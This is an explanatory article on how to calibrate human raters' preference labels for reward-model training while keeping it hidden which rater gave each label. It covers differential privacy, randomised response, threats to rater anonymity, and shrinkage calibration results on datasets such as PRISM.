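# Calibrating human preference labels while hiding which rater gave them

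## Why rater calibration and rater privacy conflict

Companies that build chatbots hire people, called raters, to judge the responses their models write, and then train the models on those judgements. Each judgement, whether a score out of ten or a choice between two responses, is a label, and the link between a label and the person who gave it is its authorship. Some raters are strict, some are generous, and some rarely leave the middle of the scale. Calibration means correcting a rater's labels for such habits, which requires knowing something about who gave which label. Raters may have good reasons to keep their authorship secret, and a corrected result can reveal it even when nobody publishes a name.

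Suppose two raters each score a different response on a ten-point scale. The strict rater marks everything two points below its real quality, the lenient rater marks everything one point above, and everyone knows this. Response A gets a 5 and response B gets a 6, so B wins on the raw scores. Everyone can see the scores, but only the organiser knows who gave which. If the strict rater scored A, the corrected scores are 7 for A and 5 for B, and A wins. If the lenient rater scored A, the corrected scores are 4 for A and 8 for B, and B wins. When the organiser corrects the scores and announces that A won, an onlooker can therefore work out that the strict rater scored A.

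*Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (Ding, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) describes this leak for scientific conferences, some of which publish every submission, review and decision but withhold the reviewers' names. In its simplest case, a paper has one lukewarm review, and an onlooker knows that either X or Y wrote it and that X is strict. The conference would reject the paper without calibration, so if it accepts the paper, the onlooker can infer that X wrote the review.

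Many results don't reveal which rater gave which score. With scores of 2 and 8 in the example above, B wins whoever scored it, so announcing the winner adds nothing to what the scores already showed. The outcome depends on who gave which score only when the scores are less than three points apart, the difference between the two raters' scoring habits. Calibration can overturn the raw result only in that same range, so in this small case every decision that calibration changes also exposes the raters.

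### How labels become a reward model

Developers mostly use preference labels to train a reward model, which predicts how highly people would rate a response, rather than to pick a single winner. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes the usual steps. The developer draws prompts from an existing collection and has a language model write two responses to each. A rater picks the better one. The developer fits the reward model to many such picks, then trains the language model further to produce responses with a high predicted reward.

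The fitting step rests on the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption from 1952 about how hidden quality turns into choices. If r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses, then

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z).

σ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives 0.73, and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. The developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over all the labels. The formula uses only differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward changes nothing. Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation, which applies the same formula directly in training the language model (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026, *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*).

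The dataset behind *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) contains scores from 1 to 5 for single responses, and strong or weak preferences between two responses to the same query. The preference data has 25 labels for each of ten response pairs for each of 50 prompts, or 12,500 labels in all. A score rates how good a response is, but on the rater's own scale. Most of the effect of that scale disappears in a plain choice between two responses, because a strict rater who sees both deducts the same two points from each, but the choice shows only which response is better.

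Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, writes the scale habit as a straight line:

score = slope × quality + offset + noise.

The slope and the offset are the rater's calibration constants. A strict rater has a low offset, and a rater who compresses the scale has a small slope. Calibration subtracts the offset from a score and divides the result by the slope. On a scale from 0 to 100, a score of 60 from a rater with a slope of 0.5 and an offset of 40 therefore means a quality of 40. The same score from a rater with a slope of 1 and no offset means a quality of 60. Raj's method uses the shared reward model's prediction in place of quality, because nobody observes quality directly.

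Standard training discards the rater's identity and pools all the labels. Raj argues that this produces a reward model that fits an average rater who may not resemble anyone in the pool. Correcting one rater's scores with a linear function of positive slope cannot change which of two responses that rater ranks higher. The correction matters when someone combines scores from several raters, or when the training loss depends on the size of a score gap as well as its direction.

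Both constants describe a single rater. An organiser who can't get them from another source has to estimate them from several of that rater's labels. This requires keeping the link between the rater and the labels, which an organiser concerned about privacy would rather delete.

### What differential privacy limits

Deleting raters' names does little to hide who they are. *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Roth, 2014) describes two cases where removing names failed to protect people's identities. Matching medical records against the voter roll identified the governor of Massachusetts, and matching viewing histories against the Internet Movie Database identified Netflix subscribers. A few hundred labels in a recognisable scoring style could plausibly identify a rater too.

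Differential privacy takes another route and puts a limit on the procedure that produces the output. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues (2017), in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis*, give the journal version of a definition they first published in 2006. Call two datasets neighbours if they differ in one protected item. A randomised procedure M is ε-differentially private if, for all neighbours D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

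Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The probabilities are over the procedure's own random choices. The inequality must also hold with D and D′ exchanged, so ε is the logarithm of the largest ratio by which one item can change the probability of any output. At ε = 0 the output does not depend on the data. At ε = 1 the ratio can reach 2.72, and at ε = 3 it can reach 20. The definition does not depend on what an onlooker already knows, so the guarantee still holds against the kind of matching that identified people in the Netflix file.

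For the two raters from the start, suppose the protected information is who gave which score. The neighbouring datasets are then the two possible assignments of raters to responses, with scores of 5 and 6 in both. If the strict rater scored A, an organiser who calibrates exactly announces A with probability 1. If the lenient rater scored A, that probability is 0. Differential privacy would require 1 ≤ e^ε · 0, which no finite ε satisfies. Dwork and colleagues point out more generally that a deterministic procedure can be differentially private only if it ignores its data. The organiser therefore has to randomise the decision, which for these scores means sometimes announcing the worse response.

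Differential privacy allows learning about people in general. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. A smoker's insurance premium may rise because of the study, but it would have risen whether or not that smoker took part, so by this standard the study has not violated the smoker's privacy. The same reasoning applies to a reward model that learns a preference shared by most raters. It applies much less to calibration constants, which describe one rater and are estimated from labels that would not exist if that rater had not taken part.

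A common variant, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small allowance δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. This allowance must be far smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, because a procedure that published each person's record outright with probability δ would still satisfy the definition.

#### Who adds the noise

In central differential privacy, a trusted party holds the true labels and adds noise to whatever it releases. In local differential privacy, each rater's label passes through a randomiser before anyone collects it, so the developer never holds the true label. Chowdhury and colleagues point out that local protection implies central protection. This follows from post-processing, the property that anything computed from a private output, without going back to the data, is at least as private as that output.

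Local protection reduces accuracy far more than having a trusted party add the noise. Suppose a developer wants to know how many of 10,000 raters chose response A, at ε = 1. If a trusted party counts the true labels and adds one random number from the Laplace distribution, the typical error is about 1.4 raters. If every rater randomises separately, the typical error is about 96. Dwork and colleagues show that the gap grows with the square root of the number of people.

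#### One label or everything a rater gave

The definition doesn't specify what is protected, so two guarantees with the same ε can differ enormously. Chowdhury and colleagues protect one label, and their neighbouring datasets contain the same prompts and responses but differ in a single choice. Jiang and colleagues do the same, arguing that the text is often public or machine-written, while a choice on a politically charged prompt can expose the rater's beliefs. This is label-level privacy, a special case of NIST's *event-level privacy*, in which neighbouring databases differ in one event, such as a single transaction or row.

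Rater-level privacy protects everything one rater contributed. It corresponds to *bounded differential privacy* as defined by NIST, the US standards agency, in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025). Under that definition, two datasets are neighbours if changing one person's data turns one into the other.

A label-level guarantee gives a rater some protection as a whole, but that protection weakens with every label the rater gives, and calibration works better with many labels from each rater. Dwork and colleagues prove this weakening by changing one entry at a time. Each change can multiply the probability of an output by up to e^ε, so k changes can multiply it by up to e^(kε). For a rater who gave 100 labels, a label-level ε of 0.5 becomes a rater-level ε of 50. The probability can then change by a factor of about 5 × 10^21, so the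 guarantee gives the rater practically no protection.

#### Several releases about the same person

Two releases that each look harmless can reveal private information when combined. Dwork and Roth describe a medical database that answers two questions: how many people in it have the sickle cell trait, and how many people not named X have it. Subtracting the second count from the first reveals whether X has the trait. Similarly, an organiser who published the mean score before and after one rater joined, along with the number of labels, would reveal the sum of that rater's scores.

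Differential privacy handles such cases through composition, the rule that privacy losses add up. If one release is ε₁-private and another is ε₂-private, and their randomness is independent, the two together are (ε₁ + ε₂)-private. Dwork and colleagues show that this holds even when someone chooses the second question after seeing the answer to the first, and even when the releases come from different places. Their example is two hospitals with overlapping patients, and the same reasoning applies to two AI companies that hire the same rater.

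The sum is a safe upper limit on the total privacy loss, but it is sometimes higher than the actual loss. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath, 2013) shows exactly how much privacy degrades for a given number of queries at given privacy levels. If an organiser accepts a small δ, the total over many releases can be well below the sum.

### Randomised response

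Stanley Warner proposed the standard way to protect a yes-or-no answer in *Randomized Response* in 1965, four decades before differential privacy. He designed it for surveys on embarrassing subjects, where people lie or refuse to answer. Everyone in the population belongs to group A or group B, and the interviewer wants to know the share in A. Each respondent spins a spinner that points to A with probability p and to B otherwise. The interviewer can't see the result, and the respondent says only whether it matches their own group. Privacy researchers now use a mathematically equivalent version that Warner also noted, where each respondent tells the truth with probability p and otherwise gives the opposite answer.

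The interviewer cannot tell whether any particular answer is true but can still recover the share. If π is the true share of A, the expected share of A answers is πp + (1 − π)(1 − p). Solving for π gives the estimate

π = (observed share + p − 1) / (2p − 1),

which is correct on average. Suppose raters report their true choice with probability 0.73 and 57% of the reports favour response A. The estimated true share is 0.30 / 0.46, or about 65%. Randomising pulled the figure towards one half, and the formula pushes it back out.

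Randomised response needs a larger sample. Warner calculated that, with an evenly split population and p = 0.75, a survey needs about 400 people to match the precision of 100 truthful direct answers. The method can still be more accurate than a direct survey when some people would not answer the direct question truthfully. In one of his cases, 60% of the population belongs to group A and a tenth of them deny it when asked directly. With 1,000 respondents and p = 0.7, randomised response has 40% of the direct survey's mean squared error, provided that everyone cooperates with the spinner procedure. Warner assumed this cooperation and called the method's effect on it an empirical question.

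To reach a chosen ε, a rater reports the true label with probability

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and the opposite label with probability 1 / (1 + e^ε). The proof takes two lines:

The probability of any given report under one true label, divided by its probability under the other, is either p / (1 − p) or its inverse. With the p above, p / (1 − p) = e^ε, so this ratio stays within [e^−ε, e^ε].

| ε | Largest ratio, e^ε | Probability of keeping the true label | Labels needed for each truthful label, at an even split |
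|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.62 | 16.7 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 0.73 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.88 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 20.1 | 0.95 | 1.2 |

The last column follows from Warner's variance formula and rises steeply as ε falls below 1. The keep probability is the same logistic function as in the Bradley-Terry model, applied to ε. A rater who follows that model and sees a reward gap of 1 picks the better response 73% of the time, and randomised response at ε = 1 keeps that pick 73% of the time. A developer who trains on such labels needs the equivalent of the formula for π in the training loss, which a debiased loss provides.

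A rater's device should apply the random flip to each label only once and store the result, because privacy losses add up under composition. If the developer could request the same label a hundred times, with a fresh flip at ε = 1 each time, the majority answer would almost certainly be the true one, and the limit on the total privacy loss would rise to ε = 100. Reusing the stored label adds no privacy loss, by the post-processing property.

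### What an adversary can still infer

For a rater who wants to stay anonymous, the chance of being correctly identified is easier to understand than a ratio of 2.72, but computing it requires specifying the observer. The usual choice is a Bayesian adversary, who starts from prior probabilities, updates them on the output by Bayes' rule, and names the most probable rater or label. In the conference setting of Ding and colleagues, this adversary sees both scores and the decision, and knows both reviewers' habits and the organiser's procedure, including its probabilities. Only the assignment and the results of the organiser's coin flips stay secret.

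The adversary's error rate is the probability of a wrong guess. If a runs over the possible secrets and o over the possible outputs, then

error = 1 − Σₒ maxₐ P(a) · P(o | a).

The formula uses the prior P(a) and averages over outputs, whereas ε uses no prior and depends only on the worst output. The two measures can therefore differ greatly, in either direction.

Suppose a rater chooses between responses A and B and reports the choice using randomised response at ε = 1. If the adversary considers both choices equally likely beforehand, the best guess is whatever the rater reported, and it is wrong 27% of the time. If instead 95% of people prefer A and the adversary knows it, the prior odds are 19 to 1 in favour of A. A report of B divides those odds by 2.72, to about 7 to 1, so the adversary guesses A whatever the rater reports and is wrong 5% of the time. The rater has the same protection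 in both cases, and the error is lower in the second only because of what the adversary already knew.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose an organiser publishes which rater gave each label in a random 2% of cases, and nothing in the rest. An adversary who starts out considering two assignments equally likely will be wrong 49% of the time, compared with 50% from guessing. Yet no finite ε bounds the procedure's privacy loss, and the raters in the published 2% of cases have no protection. Dwork and colleagues discuss a similar scheme, which publishes a random sample of records, and reject what they call its "lottery" philosophy.

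An organiser who says that raters are safe should therefore say by which measure. Ding and colleagues measure privacy by the adversary's error. Their procedure corrects the scores under the true assignment with some probability and under the wrong one otherwise. This resembles randomised response applied to authorship, but they warn that it does not automatically satisfy differential privacy, because the probability of using the true assignment depends on the scores. For two reviewers and two papers, with the reviewers' habits known in advance, they found exactly how much accuracy is lost for each increase in the adversary's error. A company that trains a reward model has far more raters and must learn their habits from the labels it wants to protect, which leaves open whether one procedure can both calibrate and conceal those raters.

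## Deciding what to hide and from whom

An organiser may want to hide any of three facts about a rater: what they chose or scored (the answer), whether they took part in the whole job or on one item (participation), and whether they gave a particular answer that others can already see (authorship). In the two-rater example, the secret is authorship. A mechanism that protects one of these facts can leave the other two exposed.

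In differential privacy, the definition of neighbouring datasets depends on what is being hidden. If the secret is a rater's answer, the two datasets differ in one choice. If the secret is who gave each label, they differ in which rater gave which label. If the secret is whether a rater took part, one dataset lacks that rater's labels.

### What randomised response leaves visible

Randomised response protects the answer. As *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) defines it for preference labels, the randomiser takes only one label as input, so it does not hide the rater's name or the item.

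Suppose a vendor's assignment log shows that rater 17 judged item 302, and the rater's device applies randomised response at ε = 1 to the answer before sending it. This hides only the answer, so anyone who holds the log still knows who judged the item, whatever the value of ε.

An observer without the log has to infer authorship from the labels, and randomised response weakens that inference. Suppose X and Y are equally likely to have judged an item, and X prefers the more cautious response 90% of the time and Y 10%. A true label in favour of caution makes X nine times as likely as Y to be the author. After randomisation at ε = 1, a reported label in favour of caution makes X only 2.2 times as likely. The ratio for one label cannot exceed e^ε, which is 2.72 here, because the rater's habits affect the reported label only through the true one.

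This protection fails when the observer knows that many labels came from one person. If the same rater gave 20 such labels, each with its own random flip, and 14 of the reported labels favour caution, the odds are almost 500 to 1 that the rater is X.

### Why missing answers can be sensitive

Participation also stays visible, because a flipped label still shows that somebody answered. In *Truth Inference on Sparse Crowdsourcing Data with Local Differential Privacy*, Sun, Dong and colleagues (2018) argue that an unanswered question needs as much protection as an answer. Their example is a patient in a medical study whose refusal to answer some questions suggests a particular disease. A rater who skips every prompt about miscarriage may reveal something similar.

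Most raters leave most items blank. In one dataset that Sun and colleagues cite, 825 workers each rated about 70 of roughly 11,000 documents. If every blank were filled with a made-up answer before noise was added, each worker would send about 10,930 made-up answers along with 70 real ones, which Sun and colleagues show can cause large errors. In their alternative, the requester (the party that sets the tasks) sends each worker a numerical description of every task. The worker's device fits a short profile to the answers the worker actually gave, adding noise during the fitting. The profile then predicts an answer for every task, including the skipped ones.

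The scheme assumes that workers choose their own tasks and that the requester is the party to guard against. It can't hide a worker's participation from a vendor that assigned the item and paid for the label.

### What each observer sees

The data vendor recruits and pays the raters, so it knows their names, and it usually holds both the assignment log and the true labels. Only randomising the labels on the rater's own device hides the true ones from the vendor, which has a reason to resist this because it uses the labels to check the rater's work. Such checks also produce sensitive records. Scale AI, a large vendor, left spreadsheets in public Google Docs that listed contractors' personal Gmail addresses beside verdicts such as "high quality" and "cheating", according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*. A list of named raters' calibration constants would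 be a similar record.

A breach can let outsiders see what the vendor sees. Mercor hires contractors to give feedback for AI training, and its clients have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) confirms that an intruder had access to some of its systems between 24 and 30 March 2026 and downloaded contractors' personal information. Bindley (2026) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that the company faced at least seven class-action lawsuits by late April. The notice does not mention labels, but an intruder who copied a vendor's assignment log could match names to labels in any dataset the vendor's clients had published with recognisable items.

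Laboratory staff need the labels but seldom need to know who gave them. When a user of Anthropic's chatbot Claude acts as a rater by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down, the company stores the whole related conversation for up to five years. It removes the link to the user's ID, such as an email address, before using the feedback, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training*. Removing the ID hides who the rater is only if the conversation doesn't identify them, and it often might. Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*, reports that contract workers who review conversations with Meta's chatbots said people share their real names, phone numbers and email addresses. Removing the ID also makes calibration impossible unless something else links a user's clicks to one another.

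Readers of a released dataset can see the answers, so the main secret at risk is who gave them, even when the release contains no rater IDs. Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023), in *When the Majority is Wrong*, used a dataset in which each rater judged the offensiveness of 20 texts. It omitted rater IDs but included each rater's demographic details and answers to a short survey about life online. Fewer than 9% of the distinct profiles belonged to more than one rater, so nearly every profile could serve as an ID. A reader who knew that a colleague had taken part, and knew the colleague's age, religion, politics and family situation, could probably pick out all 20 of that colleague's ratings.

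Readers can also identify raters from the text they write. In December 2025 Anthropic released 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to particular scientific works. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to the whole set and found 43 matches, but had no list of true identities to check them against. It therefore also tested models on 822 artificial interviews generated from public information about real people, and the best models named the right person in nearly half of them. Masking the names of people, places and organisations helped little. In a sample of interviews that models had correctly identified before masking, at least one model still identified the person 85% of the time. These figures are probably too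 high for ordinary raters, because everyone in the artificial set had linked to a web page about themselves and a long interview contains far more clues than a one-line comment on a response.

Some researchers consider the danger small. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues for releasing individual annotations of medical data with randomised annotator IDs. It argues that annotators are usually consenting professionals, and that identifying them takes substantial prior knowledge and effort when timestamps and links to institutions are loose. This is plausible for labels on chest X-rays, which reveal little about the radiologist's private life, but less reassuring when a rater's choices between responses about abortion are released with their age, religion and politics.

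People who only use the trained model don't see labels or names. However, Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, note that attacks on trained models can sometimes extract training examples or reveal whether someone's data was in the training set. Such attacks could expose raters' answers or the fact that they took part. It is harder to recover which rater gave which label, because a standard reward model pools all the labels and has no parameters for individual raters. A developer who released each rater's calibration constants with the model would remove this protection.

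### How Mechanical Turk IDs exposed workers

Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, identifies each worker to the people who set the tasks by a 14-character ID. In 2013 Matt Lease of the University of Texas at Austin and colleagues at several universities found that Amazon used the same ID for everything else a person did on its sites, though workers and researchers had assumed the IDs were anonymous. A web search for a worker's ID often turned up product reviews and wish lists, and in many cases the worker's real name and picture, according to UT Austin News' *Amazon's Online Workforce Not So Anonymous After All* (2013). Amazon staff told Lease that they were unlikely to break the link and would probably educate workers about it instead.

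The attack needed only a published ID and no statistics, so Lease (2013), in *Mechanical Turk is not anonymous*, urged researchers to stop posting IDs online. Some continued to do so, and Shmueli, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Fair Pay*, point to a 2015 paper that ranked its workers by ID in a figure. They recommend storing substitute IDs that nobody can map back to the originals. CloudResearch's *Anonymize Mechanical Turk Worker IDs* describes a commercial version, which puts an encrypted ID in the files researchers download.

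A substitute ID breaks the link to Amazon, but if it stays the same across studies, it still connects everything the worker does under it, and each study can add a detail about them. *Our Privacy Needs to be Protected at All Costs* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes earlier research showing that requesters on another platform, CrowdFlower, could gradually uncover workers' identities through a series of surveys. Very few details can be enough to identify someone. Wen and Li cite an estimate from 2000 that postcode, gender and date of birth together single out about 87% of Americans.

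Labels accumulate as the 20 reports about caution did. An organiser can issue a new pseudonym for each batch of work, so that a rater's labels can be linked only within a batch. Shuffling goes further, because an intermediary mixes many raters' labels and strips the IDs. Both measures remove information that calibration needs. A rater who gives 200 labels under ten pseudonyms looks like ten people with 20 labels each, and the organiser has to estimate an offset and a slope for each.

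### One label, one record or one rater

The organiser must also choose the unit of protection, which means deciding how much of each record to protect and how many of a rater's records to protect together.

Protecting only the label makes sense when hired raters judge text that isn't about them. Jiang and colleagues assume an adversary who already knows the prompt and both responses, but not which response the rater preferred. Their example is a summarisation dataset used by OpenAI, where the prompts are public Reddit posts and raters choose between model-written summaries. Hiding the posts would add noise without protecting any private information.

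Protecting the whole record, meaning the prompt, both responses and the label, suits users who rate answers to their own questions. Cho and Sun give the example of a 35-year-old software engineer in the San Francisco Bay Area who has early-onset Parkinson's disease and asks about changing medication. The prompt contains no name, but few people fit the description. Flipping the label would leave the prompt unchanged, so a developer who wants to protect such a record adds noise during training instead.

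Hired raters need the same protection when they write the prompts. Shmueli and colleagues rate the risk of workers exposing sensitive information as high when they produce text, medium when they evaluate text or give subjective labels, and low when they give factual labels. In some records, a user wrote the prompt and a hired rater chose the response. Label protection then covers the rater's choice but leaves the user's text exposed.

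Protecting all of a rater's labels together is appropriate when the sensitive fact is a pattern across them. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, describe investment advisers who rate a model's recommendations and whose labels may reveal their strategies and appetite for risk. One label would reveal little about these, but several hundred could reveal a lot. Calibration constants also describe patterns across a rater's labels. For example, someone who sees 200 labels from one rater, each randomised at ε = 1, can estimate how often that rater prefers the longer response with a typical error of about eight percentage points.

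Randomised response has to add a lot of noise to each label to provide rater-level protection. Zhang and colleagues divide ε by the number of labels each rater gives. With 100 labels per rater and a total ε of 1, each label gets 0.01, so randomised response keeps the true choice 50.25% of the time. By Warner's formula, it would then take about 40,000 labels to match one truthful label. In their analysis, the bound on the reward model's error grows with the square root of the number of labels per rater, so collecting more labels from the same people makes the bound worse.

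Zhang and colleagues treat the prompts and responses as public and protect only the labels, treating all of one rater's labels as a single unit. Raters who write many of their own prompts need the widest unit, which covers the full text and label of every record they contributed.

Once the organiser has settled the secret, the observer and the unit, the choice of mechanism narrows considerably.

| Observer | To hide the answer | To hide participation | To hide authorship |
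|---|---|---|---|
| Data vendor | Randomised response on the rater's device | No noise mechanism works while the vendor assigns and pays for each item | No noise mechanism works; limit access to the assignment log and delete it early |
| Laboratory staff | Randomised response before delivery | Predicted answers in place of blanks, with noise | Assignment log stays with the vendor; new pseudonyms for each batch, or shuffling; no identifying text |
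| Readers of a released dataset or decision | Randomised labels | Noisy statistics with rater-level privacy in place of individual records | No constant pseudonyms, detailed profiles or rater-written text; random choice in calibrated decisions |
| Users of the trained model | Randomised labels, or noise during training | Noise during training, at rater level | Noise during training, at rater level; no calibration constants in the release |

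## Estimating a rater's calibration, and when it can be avoided

An organiser usually has to estimate a rater's calibration constants from a few noisy scores, and correcting with a bad estimate can be worse than not correcting at all. John Langford, programme chair of the machine-learning conference ICML in 2012, tried correcting reviewers' scores and "generally found it significantly harmful", as *Your 2 is My 1, Your 3 is My 9* (Wang and Shah, 2018) reports. Ding and colleagues point out that many conferences give each reviewer only one to six papers. Hired raters can give hundreds of labels, but an organiser who wants to protect them would like to keep as few of those labels linked as possible. The organiser therefore needs to know how few linked labels are enough, and when calibration can be skipped.

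### Blending one rater's fit with the population's

An organiser could fit Raj's straight line, score = slope × reward + offset + noise, to each rater separately, but with six scores per rater a lot of the result is noise. One line fitted to everybody is stable but ignores the differences between raters. Raj's method, called shrinkage, takes a weighted average of the two:

estimate = w × (rater's own fit) + (1 − w) × (population average), where w = τ² / (τ² + V).

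Here τ² is the variance of the true constant across raters. V is the sampling variance of one rater's fit, meaning how much that fit would vary if the same person scored a new set of responses. The weight approaches 1 when raters differ a lot or when the rater has given many scores.

Suppose true offsets have a variance of 100, so a typical rater is 10 points stricter or more lenient than average. Suppose too that the noise in a single score has a variance of 529, or a typical error of 23 points. Both figures are close to Raj's estimates for real raters. For the offset, V is the noise variance divided by the number of scores, provided the organiser first centres the reward predictions for each rater.

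| Scores from the rater | V | Weight on the rater's own fit | Typical error, population average | Typical error, own fit | Typical error, blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 88 | 0.53 | 10 | 9.4 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 26 | 0.79 | 10 | 5.1 | 4.6 |
| 200 | 2.6 | 0.97 | 10 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

If the average offset is 50 and a rater's own scores give an estimate of 30, the blend is about 39 with six scores and about 34 with 20. With six scores, the blend is clearly better than either the average or the rater's own estimate, but with 200 blending makes no practical difference.

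Raj estimates τ² by calculating the variance of the fitted constants across raters and subtracting the part that sampling noise alone would produce. In the example with six scores each, the fitted offsets would have a variance of about 188. Noise accounts for 88 of that, so the estimate of τ² is about 100. In a simulation based on real ratings, having to estimate τ² this way increased the squared error in the slopes by only about 0.2%.

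The slope works the same way, except that its V also depends on how much the reward predictions vary. A rater who has only scored equally good responses has given almost no information about their slope.

### What calibration gained on PRISM

Raj's main test used PRISM, a public dataset of ratings from 1,500 people in 75 countries, which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues describe in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024). Participants wrote their own prompts and rated responses from 21 language models by moving a slider between "Terrible" and "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but did not show it to them. Each rating carries a pseudonymous ID that stays the same across a person's conversations and links to a detailed profile of that person. These IDs and profiles make PRISM unusually good for studying calibration but also risky to publish. Kirk and colleagues obtained consent,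 checked for personal information and forbade users of the data to identify participants, but they acknowledge that privacy risks remain.

Raj took the 1,394 raters with at least six scores, fitted the constants on part of each rater's scores and predicted the rest.

| Correction | Typical prediction error (points) | Change from shared calibration |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| One calibration shared by all raters | 25.52 | – |
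| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes simply from fitting each rater individually, and nearly all of it comes from the offset. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.74%. So the most useful thing to know about a PRISM rater is roughly how high that person scores on average. Most of the remaining error is variation in single scores, which no correction of this kind can remove.

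In harder tests, the gain fell to 7.55% when Raj predicted each rater's later scores from earlier ones, and to 5.88% when he held out a whole conversation at a time. The 5.88% figure is probably the best guide for an organiser who wants to apply a rater's constants to new work.

Shrinkage did worse than the shared calibration at around three scores per rater and started to beat it at five, while separate fits needed 20 to match it. Even in the full data, shrinkage helped 71.9% of raters and hurt 28.1%. It pulls the estimates for raters with few scores furthest towards the average, which is a problem if those raters come disproportionately from underrepresented groups and really do use the scale differently. Raj recommends a separate check on minority raters where such cases matter.

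These constants may measure more than how each rater uses the scale. PRISM participants chose their own topics, so a low offset could come from a strict rater or from someone who asks questions that language models answer badly. The reward model should account for the difference, but it picked the response that new raters preferred only 64% of the time. Raj also attributes most of the variation in slopes to differences in what raters value. A leaked list of constants could therefore reveal something about raters' values as well as their strictness.

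#### Replications and failures

The method also reduced the error by 9.66% on PluriHarms, where 100 people rated the harmfulness of responses to 150 prompts. Raj repeated the PRISM and PluriHarms tests with three different reward models, and the error fell in all six combinations. The weakest replication was on OASST2, a set of conversations written by volunteers, where the error fell by 1.21%.

The failures occurred on HelpSteer2, a dataset that does not identify its raters. Raj treated its five scoring criteria, such as coherence and verbosity, as if they were five raters. When the reward models were trained to predict coherence, shrinkage cut the error on coherence by 42% with Phi-3-medium as the underlying language model, but more than doubled it with Llama-3-8B and Yi-1.5-34B. The result with Mistral-Small-22B was inconclusive. When Raj trained the same four models to predict verbosity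 instead, shrinkage cut the error on coherence by 42% to 43% on all of them.

The two models that failed made nearly constant predictions for coherence. This may explain the failures, since a slope is very hard to estimate from such predictions, but Raj does not claim to have established the cause. Because the failures involved criteria rather than people, they cast more doubt on the reward models than on the idea of calibrating raters. A developer should still test the correction on held-out scores before relying on it.

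An organiser can also estimate the benefit before deciding to keep identifiers. For the offset, the expected reduction in squared error is τ² × w. In the example, this is 53 with six scores and 79 with 20. Raj adds a similar term for the slope and estimates the variances from a short pilot. The forecasts were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual gain on four datasets of numerical ratings. But on MultiPref, which records preferences on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a gain of 18% and the actual gain was 0.5%. With numerical scores, at least, an organiser could collect identifiers for a pilot and drop them afterwards if the forecast gain is small.

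### Demographic groups in place of identifiers

Calibrating by group would be more private, because an organiser could estimate one offset for, say, women under 30 and discard the individual IDs. Raj tested whether PRISM raters' constants varied with age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English. Only the relationship between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and it explained 1.8% of the variance. Replacing IDs with these groups would therefore lose nearly all of the benefit.

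*Response Style Characterization for Repeated Measures Using the Visual Analogue Scale* (2024) also found that people used rating sliders differently, for instance in how strongly they favoured the midpoint, and that these habits had little to do with personality.

A result from Fleisig and colleagues seems to contradict this. Their language model predicted how offensive each rater would find a text, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its average error was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.92 when they added an ID for each rater, and 0.69 when they added demographic details and survey answers instead. But those details form nearly unique profiles that can themselves serve as IDs. The model also handled bare IDs poorly. Earlier research on the same data had reached an error of 0.61 with a different model that used both demographics and IDs.

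A cruder profile showed some promise. Using only a rater's race, social media use and opinion on whether toxic posts are a problem reduced the error to 0.79, about half of the improvement from the full profile. An average of 31 raters shared each combination of answers, although group sizes varied enormously. Offensiveness ratings depend heavily on opinions, which a survey can ask about, but few people could say how many points stricter than average they are.

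### What a comparison cancels

When one rater judges two responses, the difference between the expected scores is

(slope × r(A) + offset) − (slope × r(B) + offset) = slope × (r(A) − r(B)).

The offset cancels when two responses are compared, and a positive slope cannot change the sign of the difference between them. Calibration therefore can't improve pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model gives the higher reward to the response that the rater preferred. Raj measured 68.34% with either the shared calibration or shrinkage, even though one of the 1,394 raters had a slightly negative slope. A developer who looked only at pair accuracy would wrongly conclude that calibration had no effect.

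The size of the gap does change, and the Bradley-Terry loss depends on it. On held-out pairs, this loss fell by 5.7% on average. It barely changed for the median pair, and a minority of unusual raters accounted for the improvement.

Raj does report large gains in pair accuracy (9 to 13 percentage points) from a different procedure, which relabels the training pairs using the corrected rewards and trains a new language model on them. But if the new labels record only which response scored higher for the same rater, the uncorrected rewards would have produced identical labels. The gain may then come from the relabelling rather than the calibration.

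On PRISM, most of the gain from calibration came from correcting the offset. Because the offset cancels in choices, collecting choices instead of single scores removes much of the reason to know who gave which label.

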